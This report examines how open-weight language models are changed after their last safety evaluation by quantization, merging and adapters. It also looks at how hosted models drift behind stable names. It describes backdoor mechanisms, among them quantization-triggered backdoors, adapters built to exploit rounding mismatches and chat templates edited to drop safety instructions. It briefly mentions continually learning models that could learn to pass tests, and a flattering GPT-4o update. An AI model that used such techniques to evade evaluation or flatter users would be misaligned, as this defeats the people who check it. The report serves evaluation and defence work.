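# Model changes after the last safety evaluation as a stage in attack taxonomies

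## How released models are quantized, merged and fitted with adapters

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Weights are numbers that a model learns in training, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing such releases, describes them as defining the model's behaviour. A large model has billions of weights, usually published as 16-bit numbers. People in the field call this format full precision, though the term used to mean 32 bits.

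Many people then run a modified version of the published model. They download a copy that a third party has compressed to fit a smaller machine, download a blend of two models, or load a small extra file that gives the model a new skill or style. Developers test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, on the files they have at that time, so the version a user runs may well be one that nobody has tested.

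Quantizing a model, merging it with others and adding adapters can happen before or after its last safety evaluation, and published taxonomies place these changes in different stages. This complicates the work of security researchers who sort attacks on language models by the stage of a model's life in which they occur.

### Safety evaluations and backdoors

A safety evaluation tests a model for harmful behaviour or capabilities, and somebody uses the result to approve the model for release or use. Evaluators typically give the model a fixed set of prompts and score the answers. They may count how often it helps with requests it should refuse, or measure how well it answers questions that would matter to someone building a weapon. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assessed how well they resisted tampering, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling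 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in dangerous biology. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. Comparisons like these help in judging how much a release would add to what people can get elsewhere.

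The developer has to assess the risks of modification before release because a release cannot be undone. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can modify them, train them further, host them or pass them on without the developer's knowledge. For that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case risk assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning, meaning further training by someone who wants the model to do harm. It also acknowledges that it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

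Ordinary tests are weakest against a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature, the trigger. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Early triggers were single words, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, trace their spread to long text templates, topics, cues in another language and even the vectors of numbers that represent words inside the model, and therefore prefer to think of a trigger as a conditional pattern. Evaluators who don't know the pattern probably won't include it in their prompts, so the model will pass.

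### What the three operations do to the weights

Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits, and its main purpose is to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which brings it within reach of an ordinary laptop. Quantized models are often faster as well as smaller, as *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, points out. The price is rounding. In the simplest scheme, software picks a step size $s$ and moves each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of it:

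$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

Quantizing a weight of 0.62 with a step of 0.25 changes it to 0.50, because 0.62 ÷ 0.25 = 2.48, which rounds to 2, and 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. No weight inside the range of the grid moves by more than half a step, here 0.125, but nearly every weight moves a little. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so a grid with this step might run from −2.00 to 1.75. Practical methods choose a separate step for each small group of weights, and some adjust the weights they have yet to round to offset the errors already made. A weight of 0.40 also rounds to 0.50, so nobody who has only the quantized file can tell which of the two values it started from.

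Merging combines two models into one without any further training. The simplest recipe is a weighted average of the corresponding weights:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the two models, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the first model's share. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight of 0.62 in one model and 0.30 in the other become 0.46. The two models need the same internal layout so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. In practice people merge related models, usually two fine-tuned versions of one base model, because averaging two models trained separately from scratch tends to produce nonsense. A hobbyist can merge models, since it takes no training data and little computing power.

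An adapter leaves the base model's weights as they are and adds a correction on top. The common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the person making the adapter trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the software then runs the model with

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$ holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 LoRA adapter for it consists of a 4,096 by 16 matrix $B$ and a 16 by 4,096 matrix $A$, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Adapters can therefore be shared as small files, and a user can keep several for one base model and switch between them. A user can also add $BA$ to $W$ permanently and save the result, and the saved model then has no separate adapter file to inspect.

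Merging two models and then quantizing the result gives a different model from quantizing each one and then merging them, even with the same source models and settings, because rounding before averaging can give different weights from rounding afterward. For example, averaging 0.62 and 0.30 gives 0.46, which rounds to 0.50 on a grid with steps of 0.25. Rounding first gives 0.50 and 0.25, which average to 0.375.

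### How often people do this

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed its download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and labelled the methods behind the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. Quantized models made up 1.1% of those downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. The share for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes adapters, rose from 6.5% in 2024 to 8.8% in 2025. The share for merged models fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025.

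Longpre and colleagues also describe a new layer of intermediaries, organisations that mostly convert and repackage other people's models. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. These figures don't show how many models went untested, because some developers publish quantized versions of their own models and may well test them. Downloads are also only a rough proxy for use.

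A derivative is a model made from another model's weights, by fine-tuning or any of the operations above, and derivatives form family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 are quantizations and 5 are fine-tuned versions, and only two of the fine-tuned versions have children. Across the wider set of models, too, quantized models and adapters seldom have recorded children, and merges are rare.

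Information is lost as models are derived from other models. A model card is the page where a developer documents a model, its uses and its risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks the text as automatically generated.

### A chain of four models

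Suppose a developer tests a 16-bit model and releases it. A second party merges it with another model, a third quantizes the result, and a user downloads the quantized file and loads an adapter on top. The table follows one weight through these steps, continuing the numbers from the examples above.

| Model | Who makes it | What happens to the weights | The example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | Developer | Nothing further after the test | 0.62 |
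| Merged model | Second party | Equal average with a model that has 0.30 in this place | 0.46 |
| Quantized merge | Third party | Rounding to a grid with step 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Model in use | User | An adapter adds 0.08 | 0.58 |

The developer's test covered only the first of these four models. That model is the evaluated artifact, the exact file on which somebody ran the evaluation. The last is the deployed configuration, which is everything the user runs: the weights and their precision, the adapter, the template that formats the user's messages, and the software. The final value of 0.58 is closer to 0.62 than the two values before it only by coincidence, so it doesn't show that the model has become more like the one the developer tested. The test result may still hold for the user's model, but researchers have measured cases in which it does not, even when everyone along the chain acts in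 good faith.

The chain is longer than most in the family trees, though an adapter loaded at home leaves no record on Hugging Face. Its middle steps closely resemble those of the Darwin models, which their makers build by merging. According to *Darwin Family* (2026), the official files had about 33,000 downloads by 22 April 2026, while third-party copies, largely quantized, had about 63,600, or roughly two thirds of the total. For the most popular model, Darwin-27B-Opus, one volunteer's quantized copies had about 22,000 downloads, against 14,000 for the original. These are the makers' own counts, which they present as a sign of popularity. A safety evaluation of the official files alone would not have covered the versions that most downloads were of.

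### Packaging as a stage in attack taxonomies

A lifecycle taxonomy sorts attacks by the point in a model's life at which they happen. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) explains why the name of an attack doesn't give enough information. "Poisoning", for instance, can mean slipping bad examples into training data, planting a document where a model will later retrieve it, or doctoring the description of a tool that the model uses. Each of these involves a different attacker and needs a different defence. The survey therefore groups attacks that a defender can think about together into eight stages, and for each stage it discusses what an attacker needs, what is at risk and which defences apply.

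| Stage | An example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Data collection and curation | Someone plants malicious documents in the training text |
| Pretraining | The model memorises private strings or learns a trigger |
| Post-training alignment | Poisoned examples or careless fine-tuning weaken the model's refusals |
| Model packaging and supply chain | Someone tampers with the weights or circulates a malicious adapter |
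| Retrieval and memory | The model looks up a poisoned document and obeys it |
| Prompting and inference | A user talks the model out of its safety rules |
| Tool and agent execution | The model misuses access to files, email or code |
| Deployment and maintenance | Operators miss an attack or install an insecure update |

The fourth stage lies between a finished model and its use. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang assign software supply chain problems to this stage, such as files that run malicious code when loaded, altered tokenizers (the component that splits text into pieces for the model) and compromised dependencies. Adapters also belong here, since a malicious one can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights. The defences they recommend include signed files, isolated loading, dependency scans and an inventory of components.

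The paper leaves quantization and merging out of its account of packaging and covers them one stage earlier, under alignment. There it notes that the field has no reliable certificate that a model stays aligned after adapter merging, quantization, distillation or local fine-tuning. This placement matters in practice because the two stages call for different defences. For alignment, the paper recommends that developers retest each fine-tuned model or adapter update on a stable set of safety prompts. A signature on the third party's file in the example above would prove who made it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the merged and quantized model still refuses what the original refused.

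Other taxonomies divide the stages differently. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the lifecycle into 32 stages and starts a new one where the possible attackers, the exposed files or the means of access change enough to alter the security concerns. It gives quantization and merging their own stage, called optimization, and places it before evaluation and packaging, partly because a model can look harmless at full precision and behave differently once quantized. This order suits a company that compresses its own model and then tests it, but the second and third parties in the example do their work after the developer's evaluation. Li and colleagues sort by time relative to fine-tuning, which puts merging weights, loading adapters and distributing the files in a "post-tuning" phase.

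Another proposal also sorts changes by time, but relative to the last safety evaluation. Changes made after that evaluation and before the model goes into use belong to the packaging stage, whatever the technique. Quantizing a model therefore counts as development if the developer tests the quantized file before approving it, and as packaging if the quantization comes after the last test.

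## What counts as the last safety evaluation

Sorting changes by whether they came before or after the last safety evaluation only works if people agree on what an evaluation is and which one was last. Suppose a developer tests a 16-bit model in March, and a company tests a 4-bit copy in June. Both will say they evaluated the model, although they used different files and prompts.

### The five parts of an evaluation

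Five things together identify an evaluation: the artifact (the file or files tested), the configuration in which the evaluator ran it, the tests, the evaluator and the date. No single source gives this list as a definition. It is a reconstruction that draws on proposals for reporting test results. The table applies it to the chain of four models described earlier, with a company as the user at the end.

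| Part | Developer's release test | Company's acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The released 16-bit weights | The quantized merge with the adapter loaded |
| Configuration | The developer's template and software | The company's template, software and standing instructions |
| Tests | Requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and fraud | 200 customer questions, some of them abusive |
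| Evaluator | The developer | The company |
| Date | 3 March | 20 June |

Configuration needs its own row because the same file can run in more than one way. Common software can load a 16-bit file and round its weights to 4 bits in memory, so two people with identical files may be running models with different weights.

The closest published counterpart is *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a shared format for recording test results. The format has fields for who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings and the scores. It distinguishes developers testing their own models from independent testers. It requires the record's creation date, but the test date is optional.

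Most published results lack much of this information. By May 2026 the project had collected more than 200,000 results, and for about 99% of runs the platform that hosted the model was unreported or unknown. Much of the collection comes from papers and leaderboards, so the gap partly reflects what people leave out when they publish. The missing details can greatly affect scores. Published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, include 63.7 and 48.8, and Batzner and colleagues trace the difference to the testing software. Someone who knew only the names of the model and the test might conclude that the model had changed.

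Other proposals ask for more detail, which fits under the same five headings. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists twelve fields for tests of agents (models that can use tools), including the exact model version, the prompts, the network permissions, the scorer's identity and a statement of what the result is not enough to show. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording the evaluator's access and how they managed conflicts of interest.

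### Whose evaluation was the last

In the example, the company tests the model after the merge, the quantization and the loading of the adapter, so all three changes come before its last evaluation. A hobbyist who downloads the same quantized file and tests nothing can rely only on the developer's test from March, which came before the merge and the quantization. The same quantization therefore belongs to development for the company and to packaging for the hobbyist. Anyone using the timing criterion has to say whose evaluation they mean, and the most useful choice is probably the evaluation that the person running the model relies on.

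Several other parties also check models. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026), a customer service chatbot may depend on one organisation that provides the model, another that hosts it and a developer who adds guardrails and company knowledge, while users personalise it further. Each controls different components. The chatbot developer's acceptance test can cover a combination of parts that the model's original developer never had.

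Outside evaluators may also test a model before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, expects companies to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. It makes exceptions for models already proven comparably safe and for companies that cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. These versions are useful for measuring capabilities, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. But the evaluators may then have tested a version that customers never use.

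A model hub's scan is not a safety evaluation in the sense used here, even if it is the last check anyone makes before a user downloads the file. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, including code that would run on a user's computer when the file is opened, but the scanner doesn't send the model any prompts. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, so a backdoored model can pass, as can a model that readily explains how to make a bomb.

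Which evaluation counts as last also depends on the behaviour in question. The company's customer questions in June tested, to some extent, how its chatbot handles abuse, but not whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. For that behaviour, the last evaluation is still the developer's in March, and the quantization came after it. Without this distinction, anyone could move a change out of the packaging stage by running ten easy prompts afterward.

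The most recent evaluation by date may also be the wrong one to count. Suppose a third party quantizes a model in April, and in July the developer reruns its tests on the original 16-bit file. The July evaluation is later, but the developer has never tested the quantized file. To find the last evaluation that counts for a model, one has to start with the model in use and work back through its parents until reaching one that somebody evaluated. Every change made after that parent is a change since the last evaluation. A merged model has at least two parents, so one has to trace each line, and one of them may lead to a model that nobody ever tested.

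### Whether outsiders can match a test to a hosted model

Tracing a model's parents requires knowing which model one is running. Someone who downloads a model can at least compare the file with the developer's. But many people use models through an API, which sends their requests to a provider's computers, and the provider can change what runs there without changing the model's name. In 2026 two audits examined whether outsiders can link a published safety evaluation to the model a provider serves. Both borrowed the idea of a chain of custody, the unbroken record used to show a court that the evidence it sees is the evidence police collected.

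*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reviews public documentation from 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. The audit checked for a version number for the evaluated model, a version number that users can see in the API, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit what the earlier one can support. None met the full standard. The paper also reports four small experiments, including one comparing services that host DeepSeek V3 and one repeating the same requests over 30 days. Behaviour varied with the host, the language of the request and time, but the experiments couldn't identify the cause because no public information linked the served system to a particular tested model.

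The second, more detailed audit is Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* (2026), which scored nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, along with seven hosting services. Its scorecard for the nine companies has 29 questions on matters such as version numbers, change logs and the link between safety reports and served models. These companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

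For each company, they then took the most recent safety document and tried to trace it to a model that the company was serving. They counted the trace as complete only if the document named a unique identifier for the tested model, the identifier still worked in the API, and the document described the methods well enough for an outsider to repeat the evaluation. No company's document met all three conditions. Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results, but the results aren't connected to a particular model version.

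OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can request a dated version, gpt-5-2025-08-07, through the API, but the report doesn't explain how that version relates to the ones OpenAI tested. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. None of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests is the one in the report.

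Abraham and Bucknall also found that hosting services can quantize models without users knowing. Only one of the seven services, Together AI, publishes the precision at which it runs each model. It serves gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same model at a precision it doesn't disclose. A user of a hosted model may therefore be running a quantized derivative without having downloaded or chosen one. Users may not be able to check this easily with their own tests, since six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or competing uses broadly enough to discourage such testing.

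Both audits measure what companies disclose, so a company with perfect internal records could still fail. Neither audit shows that any company served a model different from the one it tested. One person did the scoring for *Silent Updates*, though a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. The study also leaves out open-weight models that their developers don't host, including many that people quantize and merge at home. Because both audits rely mainly on public documents, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be.

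### When a name no longer points to the tested system

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the general problem by comparing hosted AI models with ordinary software. A software security warning names the affected versions, and a version doesn't change after release, so anyone can check whether the warning applies to them. The name of a hosted AI model refers to a combination of weights, instructions, filters, software and hardware that the provider can change at any time, so the name doesn't guarantee that the system is unchanged.

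They describe this with a function $r$ that takes a name $i$ and returns the system that answers to it. The answer can depend on the circumstances $c$, such as the date, the region or the user's account. A name is stable over a set of circumstances $C$ if

$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

where $s$ is one and the same system throughout. If the name is stable over the circumstances in which people want to rely on a safety claim, the claim is "bound". Otherwise it is "unbound". An unbound claim may be perfectly true of the system the evaluators tested, but nobody can use the name to find that system again.

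A failed replication is hard to interpret when a provider can change a model without changing its name. Suppose one group reports that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and another later measures 80% under the same name. The first group may have made a mistake, the groups may have tested in different ways, or the provider may have changed the system, and the second group can't tell which. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of GPT-4o, which became unusually flattering after an update in April 2025. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model shortly before couldn't know whether their findings still held, even though nobody had tried to deceive them. Auditors who approve a model before release and customers who use a copy on another company's servers face the same problem.

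The largest measurement in their paper concerns a code that OpenAI's API returned with its answers. OpenAI says the code identifies the setup that handled the request, so it might have served as a stable identifier. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names, using the same prompt and settings each time. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37 for one dated version of GPT-4o to 223 for GPT-4.1, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. The code therefore can't be used to identify a tested system, but its variation is weak evidence that the models' behaviour changed, because OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code depends on and it may change when a request goes to a different machine.

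*The name is not the model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment in which one researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through Google's own service and through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to various providers. The prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven AI graders judged that the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. On a simpler measure, compliance through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days, although the dated version name stayed the same. The experiment covered one model and 100 prompts, so it shows that such gaps can occur but not how common they are. The researcher couldn't tell whether the routes used different weights or different instructions and filters around the same weights.

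A quantized file on Hugging Face poses a different problem. Its contents can stay fixed for years, so a user can establish exactly which file they have and that the developer tested a different one, but they still need to find out whether the test result carries over. The user of a hosted model may not even know whether the model has changed since it was tested. Outsiders can therefore apply the timing criterion to downloaded models when records of their parent models exist, but for most hosted models only the provider has the necessary information.

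Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two remedies. In the first, the provider runs the model inside secure hardware that signs each answer and certifies which weights and software produced it. Any change shows up as a different certificate. This requires cooperation from the provider and equipment that doesn't yet exist at commercial scale, and it offers no protection if the provider controls the whole certification system. In the second, outsiders regularly send the model a fixed set of requests and watch for changes in its answers. They can do this today, but a provider that recognises the requests could adjust its system to keep those answers the same.

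*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2026) describes a way to detect model changes by requesting a single token (a word or piece of a word) and checking the probabilities the model assigned to it and its alternatives. The method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. It works only where the API returns those probabilities, and it doesn't show whether a change made the model less safe. For research papers that depend on hosted models, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that authors attach the results of a few such checks, so readers can see whether the system has changed since.

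### Models with no last evaluation

Some models have never undergone a safety evaluation. A hobbyist may merge two models made by other hobbyists and publish the result without testing it. If one of the parents descends from a tested model, the timing criterion still applies to that line of descent, and the merge counts as a change after that test. If no ancestor was tested, the criterion can't place any change in the packaging stage. Calling every change "development" would then be misleading, because the word suggests that a test was still to come. A separate label, such as "never evaluated", is more accurate. Timing also matters less to an attacker here, since there is no test to get past.

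Outsiders can't always tell whether a model was never tested or its developer kept the results private. According to Abraham and Bucknall, for example, Mistral and DeepSeek publish no numerical safety results, but the companies may still have run tests.

A model that keeps learning while people use it raises a harder problem. Today's models typically have fixed weights after release, and developers test each new version before releasing it. Remembering a user's name or looking up a document doesn't change the weights, but in continual learning they change in response to what users do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Some users push back on refusals, many for legitimate reasons such as testing their own company's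 security. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less without anyone attacking it, so that after six months the test results no longer describe the model in use.

The post adds that continual learning at scale hadn't reached the most capable models as of January 2026. If that changes, evaluators could test a snapshot of the weights every week, but the model would already have changed by the time they finished. If the model also learned from the test sessions, it might get better at passing tests without becoming safer. Evaluators also can't reliably predict from a snapshot what the next update will do. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML paper, reports theoretical and experimental evidence that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. That result also applies when someone fine-tunes a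 downloaded model once.

One response is to set a limit on how far a model may move from its tested state before it needs a new evaluation. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when an AI system should answer and when it should hand over to a person, includes a simple measure that could serve this purpose. It is the probability that two successive versions treat the same request differently, for example by answering it in one version and refusing it in the next:

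$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of requests under consideration. In practice, evaluators estimate $D$ on a fixed set of requests. They should also test each version on a fresh set and score the content of the answers, because $D$ doesn't measure whether an answer has become more dangerous when both versions answer the request.

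The Gemini experiment shows why such a limit would be difficult to set. In two runs through OpenRouter, three days apart, the model complied with 57 of 100 requests each time, but its decision changed on 36 of the 100. The estimate is therefore $D = 0.36$, and the researcher attributes the changes to randomness in how the model picks its words. Evaluators would first have to measure how often an unchanged model's decisions differ between runs, and count only the differences beyond that.

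Even a good limit would only let evaluators know when the most recent test had become too old to rely on. A continually learning model still wouldn't have a last evaluation in the ordinary sense. Because this learning happens while the model is in use, it belongs to the deployment stage, not packaging. But if the operator distributes a copy of the current weights as a new model without testing it, everything the model has learned since its last test counts as packaging for the people who download the copy.

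## What counts as a modification of an evaluated model

After tracing a model back to its last evaluation, one still has to decide which later changes count as modifications. A developer who tested a 16-bit model would hardly call it modified if someone renamed the file, but probably would if someone rounded the weights to 4 bits. A modification could be any change to the file, any change to the weights, or any change in behaviour. The table applies these three definitions to some common changes.

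| Change after the evaluation | Does the file change? | Do the weights change? | Can the behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing the file without losing information | Yes | No | No |
| Quantizing the model and saving the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits while loading the original file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Editing the chat template stored with the weights | Yes | No | Yes |
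| Compiling the model, so that software rewrites its calculations to run faster | No | No | Yes |

Neither the file column nor the weights column matches the last column. Counting changed files includes a harmless conversion and misses compilation. Counting changed weights misses both compilation and the edited template.

### Any change to the file

File changes are the easiest to check. Two people can find out in seconds whether they have the same file by comparing checksums, short codes that depend on every byte of a file.

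A file can change completely while the model stays the same. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) introduces DFloat11, a format that shrinks a 16-bit model to about 70% of its size without rounding anything. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) describe a similar method and explain why this is possible. Some of the 16 bits record a weight's order of magnitude, and weights use only a small part of the range those bits allow, so about 11 bits per weight are enough on average. When the model runs, the software restores each weight to its original 16 bits and does the same calculations as before, so the results are identical, as *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) points out. One can check this by decompressing the file and comparing every weight with the original.

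However, compression is lossless only relative to a starting point. Helcig and colleagues mention one format that is lossless relative to an 8-bit copy of the model. If the developer tested the model at 16 bits, rounding the weights to 8 bits changed them before the lossless step, so the compressed model still differs from the one the developer tested.

### Any change to the weights

Quantization obviously changes the weights, but people often treat it as a neutral conversion, much like saving a photograph in a smaller format. The trouble is that many different full-precision models become the same quantized model. On the grid with steps of 0.25 used earlier, every weight between 0.375 and 0.625 rounds to 0.50. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, describe all the full-precision models that share one quantized version as a set:

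$$\mathcal{E}_Q(M) = \{M' : Q(M') = Q(M)\}$$

Here $M$ is the original model and $Q$ is the quantization method. The paper calls this set a "quantization behavioral equivalence class". The name is a little misleading, because the models in the set share a compressed version but may behave differently.

A toy model with a single weight $w$ shows why quantization counts as a modification. Suppose the model computes a score of $3w$ for some request and refuses if the score is above 1.6. With a weight of 0.62 the score is 1.86, so the model refuses. Quantization rounds the weight to 0.50, which lowers the score to 1.50, so the quantized model complies. A developer who tested the 0.62 model would have recorded a refusal that users of the quantized model would not get.

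Dardini and colleagues prove that such differences exist in general. Their proof fixes one input and picks a weight that affects at least one of the model's scores for that input. Moving this weight within its rounding interval, with all the others fixed, produces two models with different scores. Both round to the same quantized model, so its scores must differ from those of at least one of them. If the gap between the two highest scores is small enough, the answer changes too.

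The proof needs only some difference in the scores for one input, which could be far too small to alter any answer. It rules out the assumption that full-precision models with the same quantized version must behave identically, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often they differ or how much a particular 4-bit copy will differ from the model they tested. The paper's experiments used models built to turn harmful when quantized, so they show that an attacker can make the difference large, but not how much an ordinary model changes.

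### Why a small change can matter

How far the weights moved is a poor guide to how much the answers changed. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, study how far weights must move before a model that sorts inputs into classes picks a different class. A language model choosing its next token does much the same thing, with every token as a possible class. The key quantity is the margin $\gamma$, the gap between the score of the correct class and the best score among the others. A change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights can flip a correct choice only if

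$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert$$

where $\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert$ is the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights) and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the scores can change as the weights move. Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request begins with "I can't" if one token scores 5.2 and with "Sure" if another, now at 5.1, overtakes it. Here the margin is 0.1, and a change that moves each score by 0.06 in the wrong direction is enough to flip the choice. The same change would do nothing to a margin of 3. Because a model writes each token partly on the basis of those before it, one flip at the start can turn a refusal into an answer.

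Small changes also add up. If quantization moves each of 7 billion weights by only 0.001, the overall size of the change is 0.001 × √7,000,000,000, or about 84. But a large change can also leave an answer unchanged. Evans and Tanner show that simplifying a model's last layer by discarding the weaker patterns in its weights leaves the margin exactly the same for any input that doesn't use those patterns. The size of a change is therefore not enough to determine which answers stayed the same.

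### One adapter on four versions of a base

Suppose a company tests a content-moderation adapter on a 16-bit base model, then serves the same adapter on a 4-bit copy to save memory. The adapter file and the name of the base are the same, but the company tested $W + BA$ and is serving $Q(W) + BA$. The two differ by $Q(W) - W$, the rounding error in the base model's weights. The table shows what can happen to one weight of 0.62 when the adapter adds 0.08, again with a grid step of 0.25.

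| How people use the adapter | Formula | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Load it on the full-precision base | $W + BA$ | 0.70 |
| Load it on a quantized base | $Q(W) + BA$ | 0.58 |
| Add it to the full-precision base, then quantize | $Q(W + BA)$ | 0.75 |
| Add it to a quantized base, then round again | $Q(Q(W) + BA)$ | 0.50 |

In the last row the adapter has no effect. The quantized base weight is 0.50, and adding 0.08 isn't enough to reach the next value on the grid. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *EpiLoRA* that merging into a low-precision base changes only the weights where the adapter adds more than half a step, so it can erase small fine-tunes. This is one reason serving software usually keeps adapters separate. Erasing a fine-tune could matter for safety if it was meant to make the model refuse more.

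Quantizing a base model always changes its weights, but the effect on behaviour depends on the adapter and the quantization method. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a published moderation adapter on full-precision and quantized bases. The adapter wrongly labelled 7.33% of requests in a restricted category as safe on the full-precision base and 7.67% with a common 4-bit method, a negligible difference. However, a published adapter for financial text lost about 16 points on a standard accuracy measure with two of the five 4-bit methods tested and nothing with another. "Tested at 4 bits" is therefore too vague, since each method rounds differently. The paper's main result is that an attacker can design an adapter to exploit the mismatch between the full-precision and quantized bases.

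An adapter may also be tested on a quantized base and then used on a full-precision one. Many people train adapters on a quantized base because it takes less memory, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that such an adapter learns to offset the base's rounding errors along with its task. On the full-precision base, it then corrects errors that are no longer there. A test at 4 bits therefore doesn't show that the adapter will behave at least as well at 16 bits.

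An adapter's configuration file names the base model it was made for, and *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) proposes comparing that name with the intended base before merging. The paper attributes a 12.4-point difference in one comparison to a mismatched base model. The check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it only compares names, so it wouldn't detect that a user had loaded the right base model with rounded weights.

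### Changes that leave the weights alone

A model's answers depend on its chat template and tokenizer as well as its weights. The template adds markers that separate the user's words from the operator's instructions, and changing either the template or the tokenizer changes the input the model receives.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes how GGUF, a file format popular for running quantized models at home, stores the chat template as ordinary text in the same file as the weights, and how software loads the template automatically. Anyone with basic file-editing tools can alter the template without changing the weights. Someone who compared only the weights would conclude that the model was the one the developer tested, even if the new template left out the developer's safety instructions.

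Tokenizer changes can be harder to notice because they may affect only unusual text. In many open-weight models, a user can type the characters of a marker into a message, and the tokenizer will treat them as a real marker. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) presents a tokenizer that prevents this. Across five families of tokenizers, it produced exactly the same tokens as the standard version on data without such an attack. On a set of questions whose text contained markers, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 59.9%. The new tokenizer may well be safer, but it is still a change, and an evaluation made up of ordinary prompts would have given the same result before and after it.

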